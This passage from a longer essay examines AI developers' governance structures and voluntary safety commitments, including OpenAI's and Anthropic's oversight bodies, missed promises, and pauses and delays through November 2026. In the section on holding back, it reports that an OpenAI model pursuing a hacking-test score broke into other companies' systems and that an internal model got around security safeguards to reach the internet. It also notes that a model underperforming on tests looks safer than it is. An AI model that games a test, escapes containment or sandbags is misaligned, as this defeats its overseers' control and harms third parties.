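| OpenAI's board in 2023 | The board alone | The board | Poor | Acted in a day, gave way in four |
| OpenAI since 2025 | The Foundation's safety committee and two attorneys general | OpenAI, if the attorneys general agree | Good on paper | Fast, if the committee is willing |
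| Public benefit status alone | Shareholders | Directors and a majority of votes | Poor | Slow |
| Anthropic's trust | The directors it elects | The founders and employees, as Mowshowitz reads it | Moderate, better since April 2026 | Slow without a reliable board majority |
| Ben & Jerry's | The independent board, through the courts | Unilever, in practice | Good | Too slow to stop Unilever |
| Danish foundations | The foundation, under state supervision | The foundation, if the authorities agree | Good | Fast |

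OpenAI's arrangement now has stronger powers than Anthropic's, but the people in it are less disinterested. OpenAI's committee can halt a particular model, and the company would find it hard to abolish that power quietly. But most of the people above the committee also govern the business that would lose money from a halt. Anthropic's trustees have no such conflict, but they have no explicit power to halt a release, and insiders may be able to remove them. Neither company has combined the two strengths, which a developer could do by giving a veto to people like Anthropic's trustees and recording it in an agreement with an attorney general.

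Even with such a veto, the guardians would need a way to keep the halted work from moving to another company, which was the problem in 2023. Contracts could help, for example by barring a cloud provider from hiring a developer's staff during a safety dispute, although California law makes it difficult to stop employees from changing jobs. The risk would also be smaller if every large rival were under similar restraints, because staff who left would find the same rules at their next employer.

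### Weak, captured or mistaken guardians

A board with power over a company may itself be weak-willed. OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, then gave in to pressure to reinstate him within days. On Holton's theory, this was weak only if they had resolved in advance to withstand that pressure and had no good reason to reconsider. They had probably made no such resolution, because the independent review found that they hadn't expected to destabilise the company. They also had a good reason to reconsider once they learned that Altman and the staff might continue at Microsoft. Their main failure was that they didn't prepare well enough. Before acting, they could have lined up a permanent successor, consulted Microsoft and written a fuller explanation.

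Capture is harder to see. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and Frazier calls the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Cuéllar moved from the trust to a senior job at the company. That doesn't show he was lenient as a trustee, but if trustees can expect such jobs, they have a financial reason to stay on good terms with management even though they own no shares. Anthropic could reduce this risk by barring trustees from working for it for a few years after they leave the trust. The trust's control of the board also exempts Anthropic from a stock-exchange rule requiring an independent nominating committee, and the company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

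Guardians who are independent and determined can still make the wrong decision. A trust might hold back a model that would have made hospitals safer, or delay a careful developer until a careless one overtook it. Fried argues that people who design a structure should imagine it in the hands of successors "who are not as congenial", because the structure may have to work for decades. He and Reiter note that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who both left OpenAI and founded AI companies, didn't give their companies guardians. The two founders may have concluded from what happened at OpenAI in 2023 that guardians do harm, or they may just have preferred to keep control.

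If Mowshowitz is right about their powers, Anthropic's founders and employees can correct a mistaken trust, but they can also remove one that is right. Delaying the effect of a vote to dissolve the trust would separate these cases better than requiring a larger majority. With a one-year delay, the founders could still remove trustees who were persistently wrong, but not in time to win an argument about next month's launch.

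## What developers did when commitments became costly

Researchers have begun to count how many public promises AI developers keep. Most of the promises they can count were easy to keep, so a high score is weak evidence of what a developer would do under pressure. Better evidence comes from the few cases where a developer stood to lose money or time by keeping its word, or held back without having promised to.

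### Compliance in public documents

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the request of the White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, protect the models' weights, reward outsiders who found security flaws, and report publicly on what the models could and couldn't do. There was no penalty for breaking these commitments, and nobody was responsible for monitoring them.

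Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 short excerpts. A company got a point for each excerpt if its own publications showed that it had done what the excerpt describes. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with four (13%). Apple had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024.

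The sixteen companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, with an average of 17%. Three of the excerpts concerned this, and the companies earned about eight of the 48 available points. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any.

The zeros don't prove that the other eleven companies broke their commitments. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights, since the details could help thieves. Some of the eleven hardly develop models at all. The method can also overrate a company, because Wang and colleagues relied only on what companies chose to disclose about themselves, not on leaks or journalism. Large developers also had their own reasons to fund safety research and pay people who found security flaws, so they might have earned many of their points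 without making any commitments.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

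The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, so the grades partly reflect their view of how much safety is enough. The finding about pauses depends less on that view, since anyone can compare the old texts with the new ones. Anthropic still got the best grade for its safety framework, a B-, five months after it dropped its pause commitment. The reviewers must have given considerable weight to the rest of the policy or considered the other companies' frameworks even weaker.

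### The precedent of Responsible Care

The American chemical industry has a longer record of voluntary commitments. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. Five years later its main trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on safety and pollution that all members had to accept. The programme had no explicit sanctions for members that ignored the codes.

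In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of the Responsible Care programme with other chemical firms, using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. They found that members polluted more than other firms in the same lines of business and, after the programme began, reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. One explanation is that a polluting firm gets the same credit for belonging as a clean one, and needs it more.

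Wang and colleagues ranked AI developers on disclosure, and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. This result is not directly comparable with the opposite pattern King and Lenox found among chemical firms, because they measured emissions. Members of Responsible Care would probably also have done well if someone had scored chemical firms on their published safety policies. AI risk has no equivalent of an emissions register, so nobody can yet repeat King and Lenox's study on AI developers.

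### Missed and disputed commitments

Some of the best-documented lapses are small ones that Anthropic reported itself. Besides the round of tests it finished three days late, it disclosed in October 2024 that it hadn't been clear about where to record changes to its tests. It had also run some tests without standard techniques, such as asking a model to reason step by step, that might have slightly improved the model's performance. This last lapse matters most, because a model that underperforms in a test looks safer than it is. Anthropic judged that none of the lapses had created more than minimal risk. Outsiders couldn't check that judgment, but a company that saw its policy as just for show would have had little reason to publish the list.

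OpenAI failed to keep a larger promise, according to people who knew the work. In July 2023 it set up a team to find ways of controlling AI much more capable than people, and said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*). Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team.

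The wording left unclear how much computing power OpenAI had promised. If OpenAI meant a fifth of its 2023 total, spread evenly over four years, and its computing power doubled every year, the team would have been due 5% of the company's computing power in the first year but only about 0.6% in the fourth. OpenAI never published an account of what the team received, so outsiders can't tell whether the team got even that much.

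Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on its safety tests for significant new models. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without such a report, and published a short one about three weeks later. Google described the first release as experimental, although the public could already use the model. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The company maintained that it was keeping them.

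As with Acme AI and its testing rule, none of the three companies announced that it had reconsidered its promise. In each case, work on the next product took the staff, computing power or time that the promise required, and nobody responsible for the promise had the authority to take them back.

### Holding back at a cost

Developers have also kept safety commitments when doing so was expensive. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, as its policy required once it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards included filters that check requests and answers, and an early research version of these filters had added about 24% to the computing power needed to run a model. They also took considerable staff time, as Karnofsky described. But Anthropic launched the model on the same day as the safeguards, so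 it spent money to keep this promise without losing its place among the leaders. It had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days earlier.

A dispute with the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, put more of Anthropic's business at risk. In February 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to remove its terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government told federal agencies to stop using Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to military contractors and a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's finance chief told a court that these actions could reduce its revenue for the year by billions of dollars. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's deadline.

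Anthropic could have renegotiated its terms, so its earlier commitment to them doesn't fully explain why it refused. The publicity took its app to the top of Apple's download chart, but the company could hardly have counted on that. It refused in the same week that it dropped its commitment to pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the company broke its promises on scaling, gives it credit for the confrontation. He has more hope for developers that take a particular stand now than for those that say they will take one later.

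In April 2026, Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at hacking than its predecessors. It offered the model only to selected organisations, so they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. General customers got a model of the same class on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction therefore cost Anthropic about two months of wider sales. Its scaling policy didn't require this, because it had no threshold for hacking. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear gain in the ability to find them. Anthropic therefore had a good reason for caution, though the announcement was also very effective advertising.

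OpenAI's pauses followed security failures. One of its models, trying to score higher on a hacking test, had broken into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said in July that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. On 18 August the company announced that it would pause some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after an internal model, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), got around security safeguards to reach the internet.

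It isn't clear whether OpenAI's rules required either pause. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for models at the "Critical" level. But a developer that has lost control of a model in training has an obvious reason to stop, whatever its framework says.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He said the company had decided to require better security and alignment for its next generation of models, and that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision. No published commitment required the delay.

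At the same time, Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later models more capable. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the announcement points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which may be a more lasting sacrifice than the delay.

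Anthropic's 14-day delay of one training run may do little to postpone danger, because most of the work that leads to more capable models continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the forecasting group AI Futures Project modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The same model suggests that if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait as AI took over more of the research, this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

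Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The statistician Olle Häggström is scathing about Amodei's offer in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the offer to slowing down to 85.

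These estimates measure the time the public gains, but Anthropic's own loss is what matters for judging its sincerity. A six-week delay could cost the company six weeks of sales of its next model and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. Amodei's stated purpose was better security and alignment, so the delay could be worthwhile even if it didn't postpone dangerous AI at all, provided the company's weights are harder to steal in January than they were in November.

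Anthropic's loss is also uncertain. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. A third replied that such a deception would be egregious and that someone would probably expose it. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but one would expect a fall if shareholders thought their company had just given away its lead.

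### What each diagnosis predicts

If developers are weak-willed, we would expect them to keep their promises until something more immediate gets in the way, then stop keeping them without announcing a change of mind. The missed commitments fit this pattern well. On Silver's account, OpenAI's treatment of its safety team showed insufficient desire, because the company had judged that the work deserved a fifth of its computing power but didn't make anyone provide it.

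A weak-willed company might also become careful just after a fright, when the danger seems as close as the reward. Altman described the Hugging Face breach as the first he had experienced "viscerally", and training stopped. The September pause ended after eleven days. This could have been a brief recovery of self-control, but OpenAI also changed its procedures, and its frontier training now runs without live internet access, which will still restrain its staff after the fright has worn off.

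If the cynical diagnosis is right, developers will hold back only when doing so helps their business or does it little harm. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's worries about AI in September were not enough to make him delay Anthropic's share sale. rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, complains that developers agreed on the need to slow down, did "approximately zero things" that resembled pacing, and then released still more capable models. He was right that the releases continued, but "approximately zero" was too strong even when he wrote it on 28 September, because OpenAI was in the middle of a training pause. He may not have known about the pause.

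Some of the restraint has benefited developers. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but notes that candidates may name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in. If restraint attracts staff and raises the share price, an insincere developer will practise it too, just as Hasty would make the deposit if trust were worth enough. The military dispute is much harder for a cynic to explain, because Anthropic risked billions of dollars over two limits that it could have quietly redrafted.

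A company that reasonably changes its mind should follow the evidence in both directions, loosening rules that turn out to be useless and holding back when new dangers appear, whatever it promised. The Mythos restriction fits this explanation, because the model's hacking ability was a new fact. Amodei's own account fits too. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he became convinced over a few months that investing in safety wasn't enough, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer as it took over more of the work of building its successors. The explanation fits the missed commitments poorly, since OpenAI never said what it had learned that made the 20% unnecessary. It is also too easy to satisfy, because a developer that alone sees most of the evidence can present almost any decision as a response to it.

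If competition drives developers' decisions, they should accept short delays that fit within their lead or come when rivals are also slowing down, and longer delays only if everyone has to make them. Anthropic's waiting period closely fits this pattern. The company adopted 14 days for itself and proposed 60 to 90 days for a law that would also bind its rivals. Its delay also came two months after OpenAI's September pause. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. But competition can't explain why Anthropic refused the military's terms, because a rival was ready to take the business and did.

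The table sets out the cases in which developers held back and the diagnosis that each fits best.

| Case | Trigger | Main cost | Did an earlier commitment require it? | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | It couldn't rule out help with weapons | Computing power and staff time | Yes | Competition, since the cost was affordable |
| Anthropic's refusal of military terms, February 2026 | A customer's demand | A contract and possibly billions in sales | Partly | None of the four |
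| Restricted release of Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A jump in hacking ability | About two months of wider sales | No | Change of mind |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | Security failures | Two weeks of some training, then eleven days of its most advanced | Unclear | Weakness or change of mind |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | None beyond a stricter standard | At least six weeks before its next model | No | Competition or change of mind |

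Only one of these five cases clearly began with a published rule that left the developer little choice. That rule mattered, because it produced safeguards that Anthropic has kept ever since. But developers made most of their decisions to hold back at the time, and outsiders could not have predicted them from the policies.

Anthropic's refusal of the military's terms fits none of the diagnoses, because the company did what it said it valued. Refusing may have been easier than pausing, however. Nobody had to measure an uncertain risk to know whether Anthropic had given in. It also had to refuse only once, on a known date, whereas a company that pauses has to keep deciding not to resume. And although Anthropic lost customers, it could go on training models as fast as before. A company may have the will to give up revenue for its commitments but not to fall behind its competitors.

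### Why Anthropic slowed down after dropping its promise

In February, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, and in November it delayed its next model. This seems strange. Unless something other than a willingness to slow down explains the delay, Anthropic apparently had no need to drop the commitment.

Anthropic's later delay was a much smaller step than the pause it had stopped promising. Under its old policy, meeting the threshold for automating AI research could have meant pausing for years unless the company used its escape clause. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met this threshold, but it chose a delay with a planned minimum of six weeks and a standard that it set for itself.

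A company can also be right to delay briefly even when a long pause would be a mistake. The commenter who noticed the transfer of researchers illustrates this with hypothetical odds. Suppose Anthropic thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic leads the race, but only a 60% chance if someone else does. If a six-week delay would raise the first figure to 82% but carry a 5% risk of losing the lead, the overall chance of a good result would be 0.95 × 82% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 81%, so the delay is just worth making. If a two-year pause would raise the first figure to 90% but carry a 70% risk of losing the lead, the overall chance would drop to 69%. The answer depends on these estimates, and a company that believes it is much safer than its rivals will nearly always conclude that it should stay in front. Someone who thought the rivals were just as safe would have no reason to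 fear losing the lead and would favour the long pause.

Competition had probably also eased by November. OpenAI had lost time to its own security problems, and the heads of the main developers had spoken in favour of a general slowdown. The same commenter suspects that Anthropic had become less worried about Chinese developers because American companies had made it harder for them to train on the outputs of American models.

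In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), published the day before the announcement, CA23 offers an interpretation on which Anthropic's strategy did not change. CA23 thinks Anthropic's conduct shows a plan to race to the most capable AI it believes it can control, then pause and spend its lead on alignment research. On this view, a promise to pause at fixed thresholds never fit the plan well, and a late delay chosen by the company is what the plan calls for. But CA23 also expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month, and a six-week delay would use up more than that. Either Anthropic's lead is bigger than CA23 thinks, or Anthropic expects its rivals to slow down too, or the delay sets it back by less than six weeks.

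Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after it had sold its shares to the public. This timing is awkward for its defenders because the company no longer had to worry about frightening the buyers. But its founders and staff still owned a large part of the company, so they would have shared any loss.

The delay has also raised the question of whether Mowshowitz will have to admit that he was wrong about Anthropic. In his article on the February policy, he promised to do so publicly if the company ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly". In his 2 December response to Amodei's essay, he wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has no choice. Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, had made much the same complaint in October. Mowshowitz (2026), *AI #197*, published a day after his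 response, introduced Amodei's essay by noting the steps that the company had taken on its own.

He doesn't concede in either remark that he was wrong, and under his terms he doesn't have to yet. Six weeks is short for an extended pause, Anthropic's research continues, and its shares went up. He would have a harder decision if, in January, the company's security still fell short of its new standard and it kept waiting while a rival released a better model.
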